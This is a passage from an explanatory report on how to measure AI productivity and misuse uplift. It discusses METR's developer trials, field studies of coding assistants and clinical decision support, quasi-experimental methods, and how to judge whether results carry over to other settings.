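Some developers submitted tasks and then did not finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those. This is worse than withholding tasks, because it happens after randomization and makes the tasks finished with AI different from those finished without it.

For example, suppose half of the tasks take two hours by hand and half take ten, and AI halves both times. The averages are six hours without AI and three with it, a saving of 50%. If developers abandon half of the ten-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the average without AI falls to 4.7 hours and the saving appears to be only 36%. Adjusting for forecast difficulty would correct much of this error if developers abandon the tasks they expected to be long, but would not help if they abandon tasks that turn out harder than expected. In the early-2025 trial, Becker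 and colleagues looked for bias from dropped tasks and found no sign of it.

Time became harder to measure once developers started working on something else while an agent ran. A job that takes an hour by hand might still take an hour with an agent, but need only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. A developer who runs three agents at once can then finish three such jobs in an hour. If she records an hour for each, AI appears to save no time, even though her output has tripled. Recording 20 minutes for each gives the correct saving of 67%. A developer can also overstate the saving by forgetting to count the time lost in switching between jobs.

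Developers also told METR that their finished work sometimes differed when they used AI. They might write more tests or documentation, for example, or produce code of a different quality. In those cases, comparing completion times is not enough to show which way of working was more productive.

### METR's six alternatives

METR plans to explore six other ways of measuring AI's effect on developers. Each makes some part of the study more realistic and another less so.

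| Alternative | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Includes people and tasks that a cheaper trial misses | Covers a few unusual days, perhaps at unusual pay |
| Observational data, such as logs of AI use | Covers ordinary work, with as many agents as people like | Has no comparison without AI |
| Questionnaires | Can cover a person's whole job | Measures what people believe |
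| Fixed tasks | Nobody can withhold the tasks that suit AI best | People no longer do their own work |
| Tests of AI agents alone | Can include jobs too long to ask anyone to do by hand | Leaves out the people |
| Randomizing developers | People in the AI arm can organise all their work around AI | People in the control arm lose AI entirely |

Higher pay could persuade some people to take part and to include tasks they would otherwise withhold, but this gets more expensive as AI improves. At $150 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it costs $300 with AI and $3,000 without. Participants give up less in a short trial, but it can't cover large projects, and they might save suitable tasks for it.

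Assigning fixed tasks would stop participants from withholding tasks, but it would not recruit people who refuse to join. Developers would also no longer be working on their own code, and their knowledge of that code was one reason AI had so little to add in the early-2025 trial. A trial with unfamiliar code would therefore probably overstate the benefit for people maintaining projects they know well.

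Randomizing developers instead of tasks would prevent them from holding back particular tasks in the hope of doing them with AI, but people who refuse to do half their work without AI are even less likely to risk doing all of it that way. The estimate would also be much less precise. The late-2025 trial had about 14 tasks per developer. If the correlation between the times of one developer's tasks is 0.3, assigning whole developers would multiply the variance by 1 + 13 × 0.3 = 4.9, so 800 tasks would provide about as much information as 163 independent ones.

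Testing agents alone requires no recruitment, but it can make them look more useful than they are. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. A developer would have to fix or discard the rejected changes, and an agent's score doesn't include the time that takes.

Combining two of the alternatives would avoid some of these losses. Researchers could sample tasks from logs of what developers now do with AI, then pay other developers well to do them with or without it. The tasks would be representative, and participants could not withhold any. Participants would still be working on someone else's project, so the result would apply better to a firm's new hires than to staff who have been there for years.

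### What METR has published since

By early December 2026, METR had not published results from a redesigned developer trial. Most of its work on developer uplift since February 2026 has used logs and questionnaires, which don't require anyone to give up AI.

*Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (METR, 2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI, and METR divided this estimate by the time each person had spent. METR counted each ten-minute period only once, to avoid double-counting a person's time when several agents ran in parallel. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged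 between 1.05 and 1.5.

METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on uplift. The AI model usually gave longer estimates than people did, and the transcripts leave out all the work people chose to do without Claude Code. Their bias is therefore the reverse of the late-2025 trial's, which was missing many of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most. (Epoch AI, a research group, has since used a similar method on Epoch AI's copy of the public code for OpenAI's Codex agent.)

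Another reason for caution is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In one person's sample of eight completed changes, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. METR (2026), in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, calls them "Cadillac tasks" if people do them only because AI has made them cheap, and distinguishes three measures of uplift:

- uplift on old tasks, the time saved on the work people would do if they had no AI
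- uplift on new tasks, the time saved on the work they choose when they have it
- uplift in value, the increase in what their work is worth

A hypothetical engineer writes documents, which take an hour each, and makes code changes, which take five hours each, spending four hours a day on each kind of work. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour. Without AI she produces 4 documents and 0.8 code changes a day, and with it she produces 4 of each.

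| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 67% |
| Value, if it equals √(documents × code changes) | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 124% |
| New tasks | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 200% |

The late-2025 trial probably gives a lower bound on the time AI saves on the jobs developers now choose, but not necessarily on how much AI adds to the value of their work. A developer who withholds a 20-hour job from the trial might never have done it by hand, and the job may not be worth 20 hours. Including it would raise the measured time saving by more than it raises the value of the developer's work.

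The distinction also appears in METR's (2026) *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, which surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged themselves in 2025. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

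Questionnaires are also subject to selection bias. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

The early-2025 trial also helps to interpret other data. Kwa (2026) estimated uplift at Anthropic from the company's report that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and nothing else got faster, a standard economic model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. But AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In the early-2025 trial, developers added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing eight by 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers the uplift to about 2.1 times. Kwa thinks about 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate, though some of Kwa's colleagues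 at METR disagree.

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic as a whole. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers and partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

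This assessment compares Anthropic with its own past, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. However, METR then has to rule out every other reason for the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but its 80% estimate is very uncertain. Outsiders can't easily check it, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

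## Testing in workplaces, clinics and other real settings

METR had to persuade developers to give up AI for half their tasks. Researchers can often avoid this problem when an employer introduces a new tool, because employers seldom give a tool to everyone on the same day. The researchers can compare staff who have the tool with staff still waiting for it, while both groups do their ordinary work. The conditions are close to those of the target setting, but the researchers control much less of what happens.

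### From the laboratory to the field

Harrison and List (2004, *Field experiments*) name six factors that determine how closely an experiment resembles a field setting: the participants, the information they bring, the goods, the task and its rules, the stakes, and the environment. In an uplift study, the AI tool replaces the goods. They also arrange experiments along a spectrum, which the teaching text *Types of experiments* describes. The examples below fit these types only approximately, because real studies often fall between two of them.

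| Type | What it takes from the field | What researchers stop controlling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional laboratory experiment | Very little: students do an abstract task under imposed rules | Least | Orne's sheets of additions |
| Artefactual field experiment | People from the target group | Differences in background and habits | OpenAI's biologists answering written questions |
| Framed field experiment | Also realistic tasks, tools or stakes | How hard each task is, and often how people go about it | The Procter & Gamble workshop and METR's developer trials |
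| Natural field experiment | Also the ordinary environment, where people don't know they are in an experiment | Supervision, the choice of tasks, and whether people use the tool at all | Microsoft's trial of a coding assistant, described below, comes close |

Harrison and List warn against treating field experiments as laboratory experiments with less control. Taking away programmers' own editors, files and colleagues in a laboratory gives everyone the same conditions, but they are conditions nobody normally works under.

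People always know when they have an AI tool, but in a natural field experiment they don't know that anyone is comparing them with colleagues, so the demand characteristics that concerned Orne don't arise.

### Four estimates from programming

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelancers to write a simple web server and randomly gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot. At the time, Copilot only completed code as people typed. The task was finished when the server passed automatic tests. Pay ranged from $20 for taking more than two and a half hours to $160 for finishing within 30 minutes. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without.

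*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials of the same tool at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company randomly chose which developers got access first, and everyone continued their normal jobs. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review.

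The other two studies are more recent and were not randomized. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers started using AI at different times. For each developer who started, the researchers compared the change in output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

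In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 users of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They matched each user who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active user from exactly one year earlier, because someone from the same year might have been using AI privately.

| Study | Tool and period | Outcome | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
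| Peng and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2022 | Time to finish one set task | 55.8% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2022 to 2023 | Pull requests per week | 26% more |
| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code, up to April 2026 | Pull requests per month | 46% more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete in 2022, coding agents in 2025 | Commits (saved batches of changes) | 180% more |
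| Demirer and colleagues | The same | Releases (versions packaged for users) | 30% more |

#### What the setting explains

Peng and Cui studied the same tool at nearly the same time, so their studies differ mainly in setting and measure. The gap between their results is larger than it appears in the table, because someone who needs 55.8% less time can do 126% more tasks per hour, compared with 26% more in the companies.

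Chance could explain part of the difference between Peng's and Cui's results. Peng's 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, and 21% less time means 27% more tasks per hour. That increase is within Cui's interval, which runs from about 6% to 46% more pull requests.

The rest could simply reflect how much of a job the tool can help with. Suppose a share s of a developer's week goes on work that Copilot speeds up as much as it did Peng's web server, and it does nothing for the rest. Output then rises by a factor of

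1 / (1 − 0.558s)

If s is 0.37, the increase is 26%. The two results would therefore agree completely if a little over a third of the job resembled the set task and the rest were meetings, reviews and harder code. Cui and colleagues also suggest that coding is only part of the job and that Copilot helps less with some kinds of code.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) falls between these two extremes. It reports a randomized trial inside a company, in which developers with AI were about 21% faster. If that means they took 21% less time, they could do 27% more per hour, which is almost the same gain as in the field trials. Peng's large effect may therefore be due more to the easy, standard task than to its being an experiment.

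Effects also differ within a single workplace. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in code repositories started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, the pattern fits the slowdown METR found on large, mature projects in early 2025.

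#### What the tool and date explain

Demirer and colleagues used the same method to study several generations of tools, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the tool. Autocomplete raised commits by 36%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 109%, and agents that work alone added another 34 percentage points.

The people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 were about three times as active beforehand as those who adopted agents in 2025, and less active people gain more from every tool. But among the most active quarter of each group, who averaged 24 and 21 commits a week, the gains were 21% from autocomplete and 62% from agents working alongside the user, about three times as much. Cui's 26% is therefore a poor estimate of the gains from current tools.

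Both recent studies found that the benefit of agents grew over time, but the researchers explain this differently. He and colleagues attribute most of the gain to practice. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth to better models. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Among early users of Copilot autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study, the gain stopped growing after an initial burst.

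The second explanation has better support. When He and colleagues added a made-up model release in August 2025 to their analysis, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so their data cannot separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that changed over those months. But the evidence against practice as an explanation is weaker for agents than for autocomplete, because directing an agent takes more learning than accepting a suggestion.

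#### What the measure explains

After people had adopted all three generations of tools, lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level, commits to 2.8 times, pull requests to 2.5 times, the number of projects worked on to 1.5 times and releases to 1.3 times. The increase therefore fell from 180% for commits to 30% for releases, with the same tools in the same setting. Laboratory studies of programming usually measure an early step in this sequence, but a firm's customers see only the releases.

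Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work such as reviewing. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A and the human work stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage grows when the earlier output rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace human work. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, tripling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 24%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%, because people still have to review the code.

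They estimated σ from the decline itself, so the model describes the bottleneck but isn't independent evidence that it exists. Part of the decline may also come from comparing different people. The release figures include only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting the tool. For OpenAI's Codex agent, that was 3,033 of about 41,000 people. But data from four app marketplaces show a similar pattern. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after their release has not increased in any of the four.

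There are two other reasons to treat the 180% figure with caution. First, it adds together the effects of three tools, which Demirer and colleagues measured on partly different groups of people, so someone who took up all three in turn might have gained more or less. Second, it is an average of individual percentage gains. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output, which is what an employer usually cares about, rises by only 11%.

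At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but they attribute only a 46% increase to AI, based on a comparison with coworkers. Developers knew that management was counting pull requests, but they do not seem to have split their work to raise the count, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality, although flaws can take longer to appear.

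### Two studies of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

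*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Within each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians a tool that read their notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits and 106 clinicians. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14.

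Both studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o (the Oxford study also used two other models), so the model alone doesn't explain the difference. But the users also differed, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of moving from laboratory to field. Members of the public had to work out what to tell a chatbot and whether to believe it, while the clinicians had medical training and software that read their notes without being asked. Isolating the effect of the setting would require the same clinicians to use the same tool on both written cases and real patients.

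The Nairobi result also reflects a management campaign to support the tool's use, as well as the AI itself. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer serious warnings unresolved than the control group, for whom the software recorded warnings without showing them. Penda's managers then coached the clinicians who had the tool, appointed advocates for it in each clinic and told people how they ranked against their peers, and the tool's effect grew. Another chain that installed the software without this campaign should expect a smaller effect.

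Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care, because the doctors rated written records and the tool checked those records for gaps. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors of history-taking, where better notes can most easily be mistaken for better care. Treatment errors fell by 13% in the doctors' ratings but by 22% in GPT-4.1's, which suggests that an AI judge may give better ratings to work that an AI has checked.

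Patients' own reports were inconclusive. About 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant and staff reached only 38% of patients. Clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before it warned them, and they may have passed this on to colleagues in the same clinic, which would cause the study to understate the tool's benefit. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

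In programming, AI showed a larger benefit on the set task than in ordinary work. In medicine, it showed no benefit on the written cases but some in the clinics. More realistic settings therefore don't consistently raise or lower uplift, so researchers can't correct a laboratory result simply by scaling it down.

### Phased releases and natural experiments

One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought researchers underused phased releases, which take little extra effort because companies often introduce products in stages anyway. Several kinds of staged access allow a comparison, but each depends on a different assumption.

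| Who gets access first | What researchers compare | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chosen by lottery | Those with access and those still waiting | Waiting does not change how people work | People save suitable tasks until they have the tool |
| One office or region | The change there and the change elsewhere | Without the tool, both would have changed equally | The company starts with an office that is already growing |
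| Customers above a threshold, such as a spending level | People just above and just below it | The two groups are otherwise alike | Customers above the threshold also get other benefits |
| Everyone except users hit by an outage | Affected and unaffected users during the outage | The outage struck users for unrelated reasons | The busiest users overload the service and lose it first |

Choosing by lottery who gets access first gives the most reliable comparison, but only until the last group gets access. At the manufacturer in Cui and colleagues' study, 3,054 developers were invited to use the AI tool over roughly six weeks. The estimated effect was a 54% increase in pull requests, with a 95% interval from a 30% decrease to a 138% increase.

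Low take-up and company decisions can also disrupt workplace trials. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Email reminders five months later raised the figure to 42.5%, but by May 2023 the control group was asking for Copilot too, and the trial ended. Accenture abandoned a second experiment after laying off 42% of the participants.

The 26% gain in Cui and colleagues' study is the effect on people who used the tool. If 42.5% of staff use it and the rest don't benefit, a company's output rises by about 11%.

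#### Comparing changes instead of levels

Without a lottery, researchers usually compare changes. Suppose office A gets a tool in June and its monthly output rises from 100 tasks to 130. Office B has no tool and goes from 80 to 90. The estimated effect is

(130 − 100) − (90 − 80) = 20 tasks

Office B's lower starting level doesn't bias the estimate, because the method, called difference-in-differences, compares only the changes in each office. Its central assumption, parallel trends, is that both offices would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If office A had just hired more people and would have reached 120 without the tool, that assumption fails and the true effect is only 10.

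Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before one of them started using AI. In the study by He and colleagues, this check found no sign of a problem, but it can't detect a change that starts in the same month as the AI use, such as a developer deciding both to work harder and to try a new tool. In the same study, however, extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

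A further problem arises when people adopt at different times and the benefit grows. Suppose a tool adds 10 tasks in its first month and 20 in its second:

| | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team, adopts in month 1 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Late team, adopts in month 2 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

Between months 1 and 2, both teams improve by 10. An analysis that uses the early team as the comparison for the late team will therefore estimate the tool's effect as zero. Comparing each adopter only with people who haven't adopted yet avoids this error, but in a company where nearly everyone adopts, few non-adopters are left to compare with.

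This choice matters a great deal in He and colleagues' data. Their simplest estimate is that adopting AI increases pull requests by 42% on average. Allowing for changes that affected the whole company in a given month lowers this to 22%. Two methods that use only people who haven't yet adopted AI as the comparison group give 14% and 18%, and neither is significant at the 5% level. (The 46% in the earlier table is higher because it reflects AI use in April 2026 rather than an average over the whole period.) He and colleagues think the lowest figures understate a benefit that grows with use. That is plausible, but the size of the effect remains much less certain than its direction.

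Demirer and colleagues' comparison with the previous year has a different weakness. People often try a new tool when they are about to start a busy period, and would have produced more even without it. To see how much this mattered, they applied the same method to two tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer, was followed by a lasting 23% increase. Even if busy periods caused that whole increase, they would explain only about a fifth of the 109% increase for agents.

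#### Randomized and non-randomized estimates side by side

Cui and colleagues estimated Copilot's effect on the same developers in two ways. The first used the lottery, and the second compared developers who chose to use Copilot with those who didn't, adjusting for each developer's earlier output.

| Increase in pull requests | Using the lottery (standard error) | Ignoring the lottery (standard error) |
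|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% (13) | 8% (2) |
| Accenture | 18% (19) | 53% (9) |
| Manufacturer | 54% (43) | 2% (2) |
| All three | 26% (10) | 6% (2) |

The estimates that ignore the lottery look far more precise, but if the lottery results are right, they are too low in two companies and too high in the third. The lottery results are so imprecise that chance could explain each gap. Even so, the table is a reason to be cautious about very large studies without randomization, because a small standard error does not account for the bias that can arise when people choose when to adopt.

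Evidence of both kinds from schools is growing quickly. In November 2026, Stanford's AI Hub for Education counted 52 studies that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

Researchers cannot run a field experiment on misuse, because they would have to give AI to randomly chosen criminals and measure the harm that followed. They have to combine weaker kinds of evidence instead.

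#### Harmless stand-in tasks

Companies already pay security specialists to break into their systems. A company could randomly allow AI on half of these jobs without telling its regular security staff about any of them. This would keep a control group and add the active defenders who were missing from RAND's cyberattack trial. But the specialists would be more skilled than many criminals and have no reason to fear arrest.

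The closest equivalent in biology is a harmless laboratory procedure like those in the trial with 153 novices. Only stand-in tasks, of the three substitutes, can measure uplift directly.

#### Company usage records

An AI company can see what people ask its models, which requests the models refuse and how long users persist. Because these records come from real misusers, researchers could use them to correct guesses about how skilled such people are and how much time they spend, and to set realistic conditions for a laboratory trial.

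AI companies' records of misuse rarely show what happened after the conversation, or what the person would have done without AI. They also miss people who hide their purpose and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. If a company released a new model in phases, it could compare how often people with and without access make suspicious requests. But more requests would not necessarily mean more harm, and a company that gets better at spotting misuse will record more of it even if nothing else has changed.

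#### Incident reports

Reports of actual attacks cover what usage records miss. Suppose a national cybersecurity agency reports that AI-assisted attacks have risen sharply over three months. It finds that the attackers used no new methods, but that AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It also finds that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw.

A typical uplift trial could miss this kind of help. Suppose each attempt to break into a company has a 1% chance of success, with or without AI. A trial that measures success per attempt will find no uplift. But if AI reduces the time and money each attempt takes, so that an attacker makes 100 attempts instead of 10, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10% to 63%. Trials of cyberattacks should therefore also measure the time and money each attempt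 takes and how many attempts people make.

The agency's report has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. Attacks may have risen partly because more criminals became active or because companies had more weaknesses to exploit. An attacker who used AI might have managed with older tools, only more slowly. Even if the rise began just after a capable model came out, the timing would not show how large AI's effect was.

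The report also leaves out attacks that nobody detected. If 1,000 attacks happen each month and defenders detect 20% of them, they will report 200. If they look harder and detect 30%, they will report 300, a 50% increase with no change in the number of attacks.

Missing cases can also distort the picture of what attackers do. If 900 of the 1,000 attacks are clumsy, and defenders detect 30% of those but only 5% of the 100 skilled ones, they will see 270 clumsy attacks and 5 skilled ones. Skilled attacks will then make up about 2% of the reports but 10% of the real total. The imagined agency found that the methods were not new and that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks, but these findings apply only to the attacks it saw. Attacks that used new methods may have been harder to detect.

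Incident reports are least useful for biological attacks, because there are so few. Even if such attacks averaged three a year, there would be a 5% chance of a year without any. A single year without an attack is therefore weak evidence about whether a new model has raised the risk, and waiting for several more years of data would mean studying models that people no longer use.

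## Judging how far a result carries over

A reader can't change the design of a finished study, but can work out how much it says about a different situation. Five steps cover most of the work:

1. Compare the study's conditions with the target setting, using a checklist like the one adapted from PRECIS-2, and note which way each difference probably pushes the uplift.
2. Read the interval as well as the verdict.
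3. List the routes to the same outcome that the study left untested.
4. Note which models people used, and when.
5. Decide which decisions the result can support.

It helps to start by stating the finding in one sentence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template that includes the people and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison and the period. For the wet-lab trial, the sentence would be roughly "Among 153 novices, access to the leading chatbots of summer 2025 changed the share who completed three core laboratory tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with the internet without AI, over eight weeks." The trial can't support the claim that "AI doesn't help novices make viruses", which leaves out the models, the comparison, the period and the interval.

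### Reading the interval against a threshold

"No significant difference" can mean that the effect is small or that the study was too small to detect a larger one. To find out which, the reader needs to know the smallest uplift that would change the decision. For example, an agency might demand stronger safeguards if a model's uplift were ten percentage points or more.

| 95% interval for uplift | Verdict | What the agency learns |
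|---|---|---|
| −2 to 4 points | Not significant | Uplift is probably below the threshold |
| −10 to 25 points | Not significant | Almost nothing |
| 1 to 5 points | Significant | AI helps, but probably by less than the threshold |
| 12 to 30 points | Significant | Uplift is probably above the threshold |

The upper end of the wet-lab trial's interval is 6.9 points, so the result would reassure this agency about mid-2025 chatbots under the trial's conditions. An agency with a threshold of five points would still be undecided.

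The threshold has to suit the task. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting in which a company lists five warning signs, any three of which would raise a model's risk level. One is a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. In the wet-lab trial, 6.6% of the control arm finished, so an uplift that large would mean more than five times as many completions. Anyone worried about a doubling would need a much lower threshold, or one expressed as a ratio.

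The interval also accounts only for chance variation. If the first step suggests that the study's conditions reduced uplift, the true figure in the target setting could easily be above the top of the interval. A reader who thinks better tools would double the uplift should compare the agency's ten points with a range that ends near 14 instead of 7.

### Untested routes and the decision at hand

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, suggests that later trials could cover people with more training, such as doctoral students; other practical skills, such as chemical synthesis; and specialised AI tools for biological design. A reader can ask whether AI would probably help more or less in each of these cases than in the one tested. If nobody can tell, the result shouldn't count as reassurance about that case.

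Whether a result is strong enough to justify a decision depends on what happens if the result is wrong. A company could reasonably use the wet-lab trial to decide against an emergency withdrawal of its mid-2025 chatbot, because it could reverse that decision after the next trial. The trial is a poor basis for publishing the weights of a later model, because nobody can take them back.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), another account of the 16 interviews with practitioners, recommends basing policy on several studies with different designs, because a design choice that strengthens one kind of validity often weakens another. Combining studies works best when their biases are known and run in opposite directions. If a study that probably overstates uplift finds 12 points and one that probably understates it finds 4, the true uplift is probably between the two.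 If both studies are biased in the same direction, their results can agree closely and still be wrong.

### Reweighting to another population

Because average uplift depends on people's skill with AI, a result needs adjusting if the trial's participants differ from the target group. Reweighting does this by estimating the uplift separately for each kind of participant and then averaging in the target group's proportions. If skilled AI users gain 15 percentage points and everyone else gains two, a trial in which 20% of people are skilled will find an uplift of

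0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 points

In a population where 70% are skilled, the uplift would be

0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 2 = 11.1 points

For the agency with the ten-point threshold, that adjustment reverses the conclusion.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the trial has 1,000 people and about half of them succeed. The margin of error is about 6.2 percentage points before reweighting and 9.9 after it, because the new estimate depends mostly on the 200 skilled participants. If the researchers had recruited 700 skilled people, the margin would have stayed at 6.2.

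#### When reweighting fails

The worst failure occurs when nobody measured the factor that determines the uplift. Suppose AI adds 20 points for patient people and nothing for the rest, whatever their skill with AI. In the trial, 75% of the skilled users are patient, compared with 10% of the others. The skilled users will then gain 15 points on average and the others two, as before. But if only 30% of the target population is patient, the true uplift there is six points, not 11.1. The researchers couldn't detect this mistake from the trial's data unless they had recorded patience.

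Reweighting also needs at least some participants of each kind. In the wet-lab trial, 84% of participants scored ten or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so reweighting could not produce an estimate for professional biologists. Reweighting also cannot produce an estimate for people with malicious intent, because no trial has included any, as far as the researchers know.

The subgroups are often too small to compare reliably. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested whether participants' background changed how much AI helped them at cell culture. It reports P values of 0.12 for earlier experience with AI and 0.27 for biology experience, but the trial was too small to detect moderate differences. A reader therefore has no good subgroup estimates to reweight, and can't assume that reweighting is unnecessary.

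#### Carrying an effect to a different starting point

Even with the right mix of people, the target group may do better or worse without AI than the trial's control arm did. Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 20% in a trial, and 30% of the target group would succeed without it. The group's predicted success rate with AI depends on what the reader assumes will stay the same.

| What stays the same | Calculation | Predicted success with AI |
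|---|---|---|
| AI rescues one in nine of those who would have failed | 30 + 70 ÷ 9 | 38% |
| The difference in percentage points | 30 + 10 | 40% |
| The odds ratio, 2.25 | Odds of 0.43 × 2.25 = 0.96 | 49% |
| The ratio of success rates | 30 × 2 | 60% |

The trial alone can't show which of these is right, but knowing how the AI helps can narrow the choice. If it mainly gets people past an obstacle that stops beginners, the first row is the most plausible. If nobody knows how it helps, the prediction should be the whole range from 38% to 60%.

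Reweighting changes only the mix of people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires either new evidence or an explicit transport analysis for a setting with very different incentives, supervision or stakes. A transport analysis is an argument about which differences change the effect and why the others don't.

### How results age

AI companies launched four new leading models while the wet-lab trial was running, according to Luca Righetti, who wrote about the trial for METR. The paper came out in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, so the models it described were already older ones.

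When a model changes during a trial, the comparison between the arms stays fair if the whole AI arm gets the new version at the same time, as happened with each new model in the wet-lab trial. But if only some people in the AI arm have the new version, the arm is no longer getting a single treatment, as Paskov and colleagues point out. A model is unlikely to change during a short laboratory task, but it will almost certainly change during a year-long field trial.

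Results also become outdated even when the models stay the same, because people's performance changes both with and without the models. One interviewee thought that even repeating a study with the same people six months later would give results that are hard to compare with the first, since the participants would be more familiar with LLMs by then.

An old model can help separate these changes. In the invented example below, researchers run a trial in 2025 and repeat it in 2027 with new participants, adding a third arm that uses the 2025 model.

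| | Without AI | With the 2025 model | With the 2027 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 10% | 20% | |
| 2027 trial | 25% | 38% | 45% |

Uplift has doubled, from 10 points when the old model was first tested to 20 with the new model. Seven of the ten added points come from the new model's advantage over the old one with the same kind of people (45 − 38). The other three come from changes in people and their other tools, which raised the old model's uplift from 10 points to 13. Without the third arm, a reader would probably credit the new model with all ten.

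### Freezing models and replaying transcripts

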